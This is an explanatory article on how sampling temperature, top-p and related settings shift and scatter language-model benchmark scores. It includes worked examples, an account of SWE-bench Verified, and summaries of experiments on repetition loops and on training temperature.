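# Sampling temperature and top-p in capability evaluations: how the settings move benchmark scores

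## How sampling settings enter a benchmark score

A language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. The model gives each of them a probability of coming next, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Sampling settings change the probabilities before the draw. The two most common settings are temperature, which makes the most likely tokens more or less dominant, and top-p, which removes unlikely tokens.

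A capability evaluation measures what a model can do by giving it a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and counting how many it completes. Because the model's answers are sampled at random, its score can change with the sampling settings, and also between runs with the same settings. Telling whether a difference in scores comes from the settings or from chance takes some knowledge of how sampling works.

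### From raw scores to a drawn token

The model's raw output at each step is a list of logits, one number per token, with higher numbers for tokens that fit the preceding text better. A function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With temperature T included, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

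The effect of T is easiest to see in the ratio between two tokens' probabilities. The denominators cancel, leaving exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so the ratio depends only on T and the gap between the two logits. A token that leads another by one logit is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5 and only 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, and any T above zero leaves every token with a nonzero probability.

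Softmax has to give some probability to every token, including those that make no sense in context, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out. Each of these tokens is very unlikely, but a vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them, so sampling picks one too often. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, called these tokens the "unreliable tail". When they sampled from the full distribution of GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model, the text drifted into gibberish. Searching for the most probable text instead made the model repeat the same phrase over and over.

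Nucleus sampling, which most software now labels top-p, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. It discards the rest, divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they sum to one, and then samples a token from that set.

Top-k sampling, an older cut-off, keeps a fixed number k of the most likely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues objected that no single k suits every step. When dozens of continuations are reasonable, a small k discards good ones. When one or two tokens hold nearly all the probability, a large k lets in bad candidates, and rescaling then raises their probabilities. The number of tokens top-p keeps varies with the distribution, and Holtzman and colleagues estimated that it ranges from one to about a thousand.

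Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it involves no random draw. It is the limit of the formula as T approaches zero, because the ratio of the top token's probability to any other's then grows without bound. At exactly T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software needs a special case. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, switches to greedy decoding for any temperature below 0.00001. Top-p and top-k have no effect under greedy decoding, because the most likely token survives every cut-off. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) found in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* that outputs still vary between runs at temperature 0, although greedy decoding should give the same output every time.

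A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show the settings at work. Suppose the logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.865 | 0.644 | 0.455 |
| B | 1 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| C | 0 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| D | −1 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.102 |
| Tokens that top-p 0.95 keeps | | A, B | A, B, C | all four |

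At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 11.475, gives the probabilities in the table. A and B together reach 0.881, less than 0.95. Adding C brings the total to 0.968, so top-p keeps these three tokens and drops D. After rescaling, A, B and C have probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

At T = 0.5 the logits double to 4, 2, 0 and −2. A and B alone now have a combined probability of 0.982, so top-p excludes C as well as D. The final draw is between A at 0.881 and B at 0.119. Lowering the temperature therefore favours A and, through top-p, reduces C's chance from 9% to zero. Because a top-p of 0.95 can keep different tokens at different temperatures, it means little without the temperature. Top-k is simpler here, since a k of 3 keeps A, B and C at every temperature.

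### The order of the steps

The example applied temperature before top-p, as vLLM does, but other software reverses the order. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, applies top-k and top-p before temperature by default, according to Debian's manual page for its server, *LLAMA-SERVER(1)*. In documentation from October 2025, Google Cloud also gave the order as top-k, then top-p, then temperature. Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* warns that the order of such steps affects the final distribution.

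In the four-token example with T = 0.5 and top-p 0.95, applying temperature first leaves only A and B. Applying top-p first keeps A, B and C, because the cut-off then uses the T = 1 probabilities. Temperature then sharpens the remaining distribution, and C ends up with a chance of about 1.6% instead of zero. That is negligible in one draw, but over a hundred such draws, C has about an 80% chance of appearing at least once.

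Two endpoints (an endpoint is the service through which an evaluator calls a model) can therefore receive the same setting values and sample from different distributions. Defaults add to the problem, because a request that omits the settings runs on values someone else chose. A llama.cpp user who specifies nothing gets a temperature of 0.80, a top-k of 40, a top-p of 0.95 and a min-p of 0.05, which drops any token less than 5% as likely as the most likely one.

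### An agentic benchmark: SWE-bench Verified

In the simplest benchmarks, the model reads a question and writes an answer, and a grader marks it. Agentic benchmarks let the model act over many steps. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used, is a set of 500 software issues that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the makers of the original SWE-bench. Each task comes from a real issue, typically a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the older benchmark, three to each task, to remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The developers judged that 196 of the remaining tasks would take under 15 minutes to fix and 45 would take more than an hour.

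An attempt begins with the text of the issue and a copy of the project's code from before the fix. The model works on the code through a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, runs the tool calls it writes, and returns the results. For example, the model might write a call to search the code for a function name. The scaffold runs the search, adds the output to the conversation, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits its changes or reaches a limit.

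The grader here then runs a suite of unit tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the original code and pass only if the issue is fixed. Others pass on the original code and must still pass, to show that the changes broke nothing else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, with no partial credit.

Scaffolds can be simple. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a loop with one tool for running commands and two for editing files. After each turn, the scaffold shows the model how much of its token budget remains. Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix, since a model could otherwise look it up. It runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its systems.

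A task is one problem with its own test of success. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including everything the model wrote and every tool result. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the attempt itself a trial.) A run is one pass through the whole benchmark with one attempt per task, and its score is the share of tasks solved.

Sampling settings apply to each of the many tokens a model writes in a trajectory, including its reasoning, search terms and edits. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified with 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 calls per trajectory. Each sampled token becomes part of the context for all later ones, and a different search term can bring back different code. The grader then marks the whole trajectory as a pass or a fail.

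In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Also, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or details of the issue text for certain tasks, which means those tasks had been in its training data. These are good reasons to distrust the benchmark as a ranking of the best models, but they matter less for an experiment that runs one model on the same tasks under two settings, because the faulty tests and the training data are the same under both.

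### A shifted score and a scattered one

Each task has its own probability of success for a given model, scaffold and settings. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Writing q_i for the probability on task i, and N for the number of tasks, the expected score is

S = (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_N) / N

The expected score is the average score over an unlimited number of runs. Papers usually call it pass@1, the probability that one attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks.

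Evaluators can't observe S directly. A benchmark made of Anthropic's two tasks has an expected score of 70%, but no single run can score 70%. If the attempts are independent, a run solves both tasks 45% of the time, for a score of 100%; exactly one task 50% of the time, for a score of 50%; and neither task 5% of the time, for a score of 0%. With hundreds of tasks, this random variation only partly averages out.

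The usual measure of what remains is the run-to-run standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run's score from the expected score. To estimate it, an evaluator repeats the run m times under identical conditions, obtains scores r_1 to r_m with mean r̄, and computes

s = √( Σ_j (r_j − r̄)² / (m − 1) )

On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of one percentage point means that runs typically land about five solved tasks above or below the average.

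Changing the temperature or top-p can change the probabilities q_i, and with them the expected score S. Random sampling doesn't change S, but it makes the scores of individual runs vary around it.

Bjarnason and colleagues observed both effects in one experiment. They ran DeepSWE-preview, an openly available model trained for coding tasks, ten times at a temperature of 1.0 and ten times at 0, using their own minimal scaffold, nano-agent. The mean score was 31.4% at 1.0, with single runs between 28.8% and 32.4%. The mean was 20.4% at 0, with single runs between 18.2% and 21.4%. The standard deviation was 1.0 percentage point at both temperatures.

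The shift is the 11-point gap between the means, or 55 tasks. It is far too large to be chance, since even the worst run at 1.0 beat the best run at 0 by more than seven points. The scatter is the spread within each group. Two runs at 1.0 could have differed by 3.6 points, or 18 tasks, with nothing changed. Changing the temperature does not always shift the score. With the same scaffold, Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral AI, averaged 63.5% at a temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise.

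The scaffold also affects scores, sometimes more than the temperature does. When Bjarnason and colleagues moved Devstral-2 from nano-agent to another scaffold, R2E-Gym, and kept the temperature at 0.2, its mean score fell from 63.5% to 34.9%. For DeepSWE-preview, the same move widened the gap between the two temperatures from 11 points to about 15. So the effect of a setting in one scaffold may not carry over to another. OpenAI had seen GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier version of the benchmark, range from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

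A score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the sampling settings together, so "DeepSWE-preview scores 31.4%" is incomplete without the other two. Averaging repeated runs (avg@k) reduces the scatter between runs but not the shift caused by the settings. A thousand runs of DeepSWE-preview at temperature 0 would give a very precise estimate of its score at that temperature, but not of its score at 1.0.

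It is often unclear how much sampling settings and chance each affected a published score. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o for the launch of SWE-bench Verified, it ran each scaffold once, with default settings or the closest it could find to the documented ones, and cautioned in a footnote that its results might differ from the official leaderboards. A single run could not show whether any such difference came from the settings or from chance.

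## Why temperature and top-p change how often a model succeeds

DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower on SWE-bench Verified at temperature 0 than at temperature 1.0. A lower temperature makes a model favor the tokens it rates most likely, but this doesn't always help. The most likely token is only the one that best fits the preceding text, and it may not lead to a solved task.

### Choosing between two strategies

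Suppose a task allows two strategies. The model picks strategy A with probability 0.55 and strategy B with probability 0.45. A succeeds 30% of the time and B succeeds 80% of the time. At T = 1 the model's chance of solving the task is

0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.525

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, giving 0.3025 and 0.2025. Rescaling gives A a probability of about 0.6, and the success rate falls to about 50%. Greedy decoding always picks A, the slightly more probable but worse strategy, and succeeds 30% of the time.

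If the two success rates are swapped, greedy decoding wins easily, with 80% against 57.5% at T = 1.

| | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of picking A | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.599 | 1 |
| Success rate if A works 30% of the time and B 80% | 53.7% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 30% |
| Success rate if A works 80% of the time and B 30% | 56.3% | 57.5% | 60.0% | 80% |

Top-p can have the same effect as greedy decoding here. At T = 1, any top-p of 0.55 or less removes B, while a top-p of 0.95 keeps both strategies.

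Changing the temperature can raise the success rate on some tasks in a benchmark and lower it on others. If a benchmark had equal numbers of the two kinds of task in the table, its expected score would be 55% at every temperature, even though greedy decoding changes the success rate on each task by more than 20 points. So an unchanged benchmark score doesn't show that temperature has no effect on individual tasks. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) tracked the success rate on each question across temperatures and found that harder questions are less likely to share an efficient temperature, although the trend is weak.

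Treating a strategy as a single token choice is a simplification. A real strategy develops over hundreds of tokens, and a model can start on one and switch to another. Temperature also acts on each token separately rather than on whole strategies. Suppose B has a total probability of 0.6, split equally among ten possible first words, each at 0.06. If A has a probability of 0.4 and always begins with the same word, greedy decoding picks A, even though B is more likely overall.

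*AlphaForgeBench* (2026), which had DeepSeek-V3.2 make trading decisions, reports a result that resembles the case where greedy decoding wins. The model mostly held its position at temperature 0, but at 0.7 it bought and sold more often and was less profitable.

### Rare bad tokens in long trajectories

High temperatures hurt performance mainly by making a model sample more often from the unreliable tail, the many tokens that make little sense in context. One such token may be harmless in a short answer, but an agent has many more chances to draw them because it samples tens of thousands of tokens in a single trajectory.

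Suppose that a fatal slip, meaning a token that ruins the whole attempt, occurs once every 100,000 tokens on average. If slips are independent, a trajectory of 20,000 tokens avoids them all with probability

(1 − 1/100,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.82

With ten times as many slips, the probability is 0.14, so the model would fail most tasks even if all its other decisions were correct.

A modest increase in temperature can make a fatal token ten times as likely. Suppose that at each step one good token has nearly all the probability and one fatal token has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Raising T from 1 to 1.25 raises the fatal token's probability to the power 0.8, which takes it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The increase is larger if the same total risk is spread over many tokens. A thousand fatal tokens at 10⁻⁸ each would become about 40 times as likely in total.

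Top-p limits this damage by removing the least likely tokens. Where one token has a probability of 0.99, a top-p of 0.95 keeps only that token, so no other can be sampled at that step. The protection is weaker where several tokens are plausible, because top-p keeps more of them and may include a bad one. It also weakens as the temperature rises if the software applies temperature before top-p. But top-p can also remove an unlikely token that would have started the only workable solution.

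If a high temperature lowers accuracy by causing slips, it should hurt longer outputs more, and one experiment fits that prediction. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested Microsoft's Phi-4 on converting nested expressions to text and back, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell from 34.6% to 12.7% for expressions nested five levels deep, but stayed between 53% and 63% for those nested two levels deep. Deeper expressions are also harder, so length may not fully explain the difference.

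The slip calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and repair its errors. A mistyped file name usually produces an error message, and the agent can correct the name on the next call. At the higher slip rate, a 20,000-token trajectory contains two slips on average. If the agent repairs half of them, its chance of avoiding a fatal slip rises from 0.14 to 0.37. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is back to 0.82.

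Some training seems to make this kind of repair more common. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the choices behind rewarded attempts become more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the model's reasoning and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. These counts don't measure how many errors the model fixed. Still, a model that checks its work should recover from more slips, and *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) hints at this. At temperatures of about 2, most of the four models tested lost a lot of accuracy, but a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs lost very little.

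### Loops and dead ends at low temperature

At low temperatures, the typical failure is a repetition loop, in which the model repeats the same text until it reaches its token limit. Holtzman and colleagues saw this in GPT-2, and it has returned in reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. It sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if the same 30 consecutive units of text appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. Small models looped most often. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped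 in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter version.

Pipis and colleagues attribute many loops to the difficulty of learning which step makes progress. Suppose the model should move on to a new idea with probability 0.7 and restate a known fact with probability 0.3. If it hasn't learned which of five ideas is right, it splits the 0.7 evenly and gives each idea a probability of 0.14. Greedy decoding then restates the fact, because 0.3 is more than 0.14, even though moving on is more likely overall. After that, the model faces nearly the same decision again.

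Lowering the temperature makes this trap harder to escape. If the probabilities stay the same each time the model reaches this point, the chance that it restates the fact is 30% at T = 1, 48% at T = 0.5 and 90% at T = 0.2. The chance that it restates the fact five times in a row is 0.2% at T = 1 and 59% at T = 0.2.

To test the explanation, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model to find a path through a graph with five branches, where it could always return to the start. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. When the training examples also included wrong turns, the model succeeded 72% of the time at T = 1. Its paths were still 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner, because the higher temperature helped it get unstuck but didn't teach it the right branch. The researchers therefore call temperature a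 "stopgap".

Models also get stuck by repeating a mistake. In one AIME problem, a model made an error about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several more times. The researchers reproduced this with a version of the graph task in which every branch was equally good. The trained model assigned slightly higher probabilities to some branches, and it favored the same ones on each visit, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same dead ends. Greedy decoding succeeded 44% of the time, compared with about 99% at the positive temperatures tested.

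A coding agent that uses greedy decoding can also get stuck when its fix fails a test. The error message changes the context, which may be enough to lead the agent to another approach. If it isn't, the agent can't reach one through random sampling, and it may submit variations of the same fix until it runs out of tokens.

Loops also grow stronger as they repeat. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that a single earlier repetition of a sentence usually raises the probability of repeating it again. In the graph task, adding one looping example per thousand to the training data pushed the probability of another repetition towards 1 once a loop had begun. A random draw can still break a loop early on, but this becomes less likely as the loop continues. Greedy decoding follows only one path, so a loop can continue until it reaches the token limit, as *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*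 (2025) notes.

An attempt that gets stuck repeating itself usually counts as a failure on a benchmark, and it can use every token it is allowed. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran two 1.5-billion-parameter models with greedy decoding on two sets of mathematics problems. Between 26% and 32% of the responses didn't finish within the token limit, and most of those contained a fixed repeating phrase.

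Some loops may not lower the score, because loops are more common on hard problems, which the model might have failed anyway. At temperature 0, one model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped on 51% of its attempts at hard problems and 13% of its attempts at easy ones.

Several developers warn against low temperatures for this reason. DeepSeek found that greedy decoding of long reasoning led to more repetition and to scores that varied significantly between checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). It therefore evaluated its models in *DeepSeek-R1* at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Alibaba's Qwen team recommends the same values, with a top-k of 20, for the thinking mode of its 2025 model family, Qwen3. In its documentation, the team tells users in capital letters not to use greedy decoding because it can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions".

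Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks. The guide gives no measurements of how often lower temperatures cause looping or how much they reduce benchmark scores. Google later stopped letting users change the sampling settings.

In a post on Google's forum, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer reported running hundreds of programming problems at temperature 0 and seeing the model get stuck in such a loop while reasoning in 3% to 5% of responses. On a problem about flipping bits, it checked one number after another until it reached the token limit, and the endpoint returned the unfinished reasoning as if it were the final answer. A Google employee could not reproduce the loop, and nobody in the thread compared temperatures,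 so the low setting is a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

Independent evidence for the warnings is better for open models. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's sampling settings produced less repetition and higher accuracy than greedy decoding, both for its own model and for the model it started from. The researchers still used greedy decoding in their main experiment, partly to make the results easier to reproduce, though repetition loops may have lowered the scores.

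The warnings apply mainly to reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several models trained only to follow instructions. The Phi-4 experiment shows that greedy decoding can be best for some models and tasks.

### Matching the training temperature

Google explains its advice by saying that Gemini 3's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting". This resembles a common hypothesis that a model trained by reinforcement learning at one temperature should do best near that temperature when tested.

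During reinforcement learning, the model samples its attempts at some training temperature. A grader scores them, and training adjusts the logits so that sampling at that temperature succeeds more often. If the test temperature is different, the model samples from a distribution that training did not directly optimize.

The formula for temperature shows the size of the change. If training at temperature T_train produces a probability p for a token, testing at temperature T gives that token a probability proportional to

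p^(T_train / T)

If a model is trained at temperature 1.0 and tested at 0.6, the exponent is 1.67, so a token that was three times as likely as another during training becomes about six times as likely in the test. If the two temperatures are equal, the exponent is 1 and the probabilities don't change.

Developers choose a training temperature partly to make the model try varied solutions, so that training can find better ones. The temperature that produces useful variety may not be the one that gives the best score after training. In *T1* (2025), reinforcement learning at temperatures of 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps, while 1.2 worked better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training on code at lower temperatures produced weaker models, although high temperatures risked making training unstable.

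A proper test would train copies of one model at several temperatures, then score each copy at several temperatures. If the hypothesis is right, each copy should do best near its own training temperature. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here reports that full comparison.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes training copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics at temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0, with tests run at 0.6 by default.

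| Training temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64.6% | 52.4% | 50.1% | 45.6% |
| 0.85 | 67.6% | 56.8% | 52.1% | 47.1% |
| 1.0 | 65.3% | 56.7% | 51.6% | 45.7% |

The copy trained at 0.6, which matched the test temperature, came last on all four benchmarks, though by only 0.1 points on the fourth. This is evidence against choosing a low training temperature just to match the test. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because that copy explored less in training and probably learned less. The copies trained at 0.85 and 1.0 might have scored higher still at their own temperatures, but the researchers compared test temperatures only on the model before reinforcement learning.

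POLARIS, an open recipe for reinforcement learning, also sets training and test temperatures separately. ByteDance Seed's *Seed's Open-Source RL Recipe Makes 4B Model Rival 235B on Math Reasoning* describes a range of temperatures over which a model's performance barely changes, and from which test temperatures usually come. POLARIS starts training above this range, where performance drops slightly but the attempts are much more varied. For Qwen3-4B, the starting temperature was 1.4. According to HKUNLP, a University of Hong Kong research group that worked on the recipe, the temperature rises as training proceeds. The best range may therefore move during training, and a range measured beforehand may not suit the finished model.

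The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that training changes how a model responds to temperature. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a base model got worse above a temperature of 1.0, while the version trained by reinforcement learning stayed fairly stable. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) found that higher test temperatures often improved models trained by reinforcement learning but consistently hurt models trained to be more confident in their own predictions. Neither result shows that the best test temperature equals the training temperature, and there is little reason to match the two exactly when a model is stable across temperatures.

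The strict hypothesis is therefore plausible but largely untested. DeepSeek's practice doesn't settle it either. The company trained DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of 1 in the first stage of reinforcement learning, lowered it to 0.7 in the second because higher values in that stage led to incoherent text, and then evaluated the model at 0.6.

Evaluators who want to match the training temperature often can't find it. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) classified 105 reports, recipes and papers on this kind of training, and 50 of them, including most technical reports on large models, omitted the sampling settings used in training. Of the 55 that included them, only 7 used a cut-off such as top-p or top-k. The familiar published values, such as a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20, are evaluation settings, so they reveal little about how the developer trained the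 model.

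## How far scores moved when experimenters varied the settings

The February 2026 experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues is the best measurement of how temperature affects scores on an agentic benchmark. They tested three models with public weights on SWE-bench Verified: Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B after further training on coding tasks; and Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, and nano-agent, the researchers' own scaffold, which none of the models could have been trained on. DeepSWE-preview's score with nano-agent fell by 11 points at temperature 0.

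In each scaffold, every model ran ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times with greedy decoding. These 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature produced the study's 60,000 trajectories.

On R2E-Gym, greedy decoding lowered DeepSWE-preview's mean score even more, by 15.2 points, from 34.4% to 19.2%. The other two models' scores changed little. Devstral-2 gained 0.3 points on nano-agent and 0.5 on R2E-Gym. Qwen3-32B scored 16.4% at both temperatures on nano-agent and fell from 23.9% to 22.3% on R2E-Gym.

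Scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Averaging ten runs reduces this noise, giving each change a standard error (its typical chance error) of 0.4 to 0.7 points. DeepSWE-preview's losses are more than 20 times their standard errors, while Devstral-2's gains are smaller than theirs. Qwen3-32B's 1.6-point drop is about 2.2 times its standard error. That would pass the usual significance test if it were the only comparison, but one borderline result among several is weak evidence.

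The flat scores come from a narrower range of temperatures than the drop. Devstral-2 started at 0.2, where a token that leads another by one logit is already about 150 times as likely, so the switch to greedy decoding changed little. Its scores don't show how the model would perform at a temperature of 1.0. Qwen3-32B started at 0.6, with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20.

DeepSWE-preview is a further-trained copy of Qwen3-32B, so the gap between their scores measures the effect of the extra training. At the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE-preview scored 15 points higher than Qwen3-32B on nano-agent and 10.5 points higher on R2E-Gym. Under greedy decoding (temperature 0), it scored 4 points higher on nano-agent and 3 points lower on R2E-Gym. An evaluator who set both models to temperature 0 to compare them fairly would have concluded that the training did little or even lowered performance.

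Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the lower score at temperature 0 to a lack of exploration, since random sampling lets the model try approaches that greedy decoding never reaches. Repetition loops would also lower the score at temperature 0, and a mismatch with the training temperature might too. Two temperatures per model are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### A small test that found almost nothing

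In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) varied the temperature for four other models and saw almost no effect. The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They had separate tools to search for articles, read them and submit an answer. Each model attempted 20 questions five times at each of three temperatures.

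| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 87% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (with top-p 0.95) | 75% | 76% | 75% |

No model's score changed by more than two points, but a test this small can detect only large effects. Each score rests on 100 attempts. If every question had an 85% chance of success, the standard deviation of such a score would be

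√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 3.6 points

and the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 5 points. A real effect of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. An effect of 15 points, like DeepSWE-preview's loss on R2E-Gym, would probably have shown up.

The true noise is somewhat smaller, because questions that a model always or never answers correctly add none. The choice of questions is a bigger worry. At temperature 0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro almost always repeated the same sequence of actions, so four of the five attempts added little information. Their scores of 85% and 75% match 17 and 15 correct answers out of 20. Each question is worth 5 percentage points, so a different set of 20 could give a different result.

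The trajectories were also short. The four models in Mehta's main experiment averaged between 4 and 5.5 steps per question, compared with about 31 tool calls per trajectory on SWE-bench Verified, so they had fewer chances to get stuck in a loop or make a slip.

GPT-4o, an older model that Mehta tested separately, was an exception. It scored nine points higher at temperature 0, while DeepSWE-preview scored lower. But chance could produce a nine-point gap in a test of the same size.

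### Short answers and long reasoning

Earlier studies mostly found small effects or an advantage for greedy decoding. Renze and Guven (2024) found no significant effect between temperatures of 0 and 1 on multiple-choice problems. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that greedy decoding usually outperformed sampling, although the gap varied by model. La Rosa (2026), who reviews several of the earlier studies in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, objects that studies of temperature either stopped at 1.0 or used tasks on which the models' accuracy was already low.

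There is a simple reason why greedy decoding should do well when the answer is a single token. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, and its probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. If it gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, greedy decoding is right 70% of the time. Sampling at T = 1 is right with probability

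0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

because the model must both pick an option and have that option turn out correct. For a calibrated model the sum of squares can never exceed the largest probability, so greedy decoding never does worse. The gap almost disappears when the model is confident. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, it is 98% against 96%.

This argument fails when the model reasons at length before answering, because picking the most likely token at each step may not lead to the answer the model would reach most often. The model may also get stuck in a loop and never answer.

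In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested six models at different temperatures on 123 problems from the AIME and HMMT math contests, with a top-p of 0.95 and up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The models solved 30.6% of the problems with greedy decoding, 42.4% at a temperature of 0.6, 37.5% at 1.0 and 27.4% at 1.3.

On a second set of problems, four models scored 57.2% at temperature 0.6 and 57.1% at 1.0, but only 42.1% with greedy decoding. Loops account for much of the drop under greedy decoding, as between 50% and 61% of greedy attempts across the two sets ended in one. Greedy decoding therefore lowered scores on both sets, while raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered them by five points on the first set only.

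The 2026 paper *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* reports a smaller gain for Qwen3-32B with its weights compressed to two bits each. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 lifted accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%, cut the share of outputs with loops from 28.8% to 18.0%, and shortened the average output by about 30%. A similarly compressed Qwen3-8B scored 16% to 17% at both temperatures, since nearly all its outputs looped or ran to the token limit.

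Some models do better at low temperatures. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports that the success rate of ministral-3, a 14-billion-parameter model, on mechanics problems fell from 54% to 42% as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. The success rates of two Gemma 4 models from Google hardly changed. The researchers chose temperature 0 for models that don't reason at length and the default, usually about 1, for those that do.

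### When the temperature is too high

Raising the temperature above a model's usual range can reduce scores even more than lowering it to 0. La Rosa tested 13 open models with up to 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, without any cut-off. The benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options. The MMLU-Pro prompt asked the models to reason before choosing.

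When the temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. At a temperature of 1.0, 12 of the 13 models still held their accuracy, but Llama-3.1-8B had already lost about 8 points.

The six fragile models mostly failed by not finishing. The share of their attempts that hit the token limit or gave no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share with a wrong answer did not rise. Later training also made a difference. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B start from the same base model, but Hermes-3-8B lost 19 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 38.

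La Rosa used only 50 questions per benchmark, and the MMLU-Pro questions were all about business. The 95% confidence interval for Llama-3.1-8B's loss is wide, from 28 to 48 points, but far from zero. On a second sample, with questions from all subjects, Llama-3.1-8B's score again dropped much more than the scores of the two models tested alongside it.

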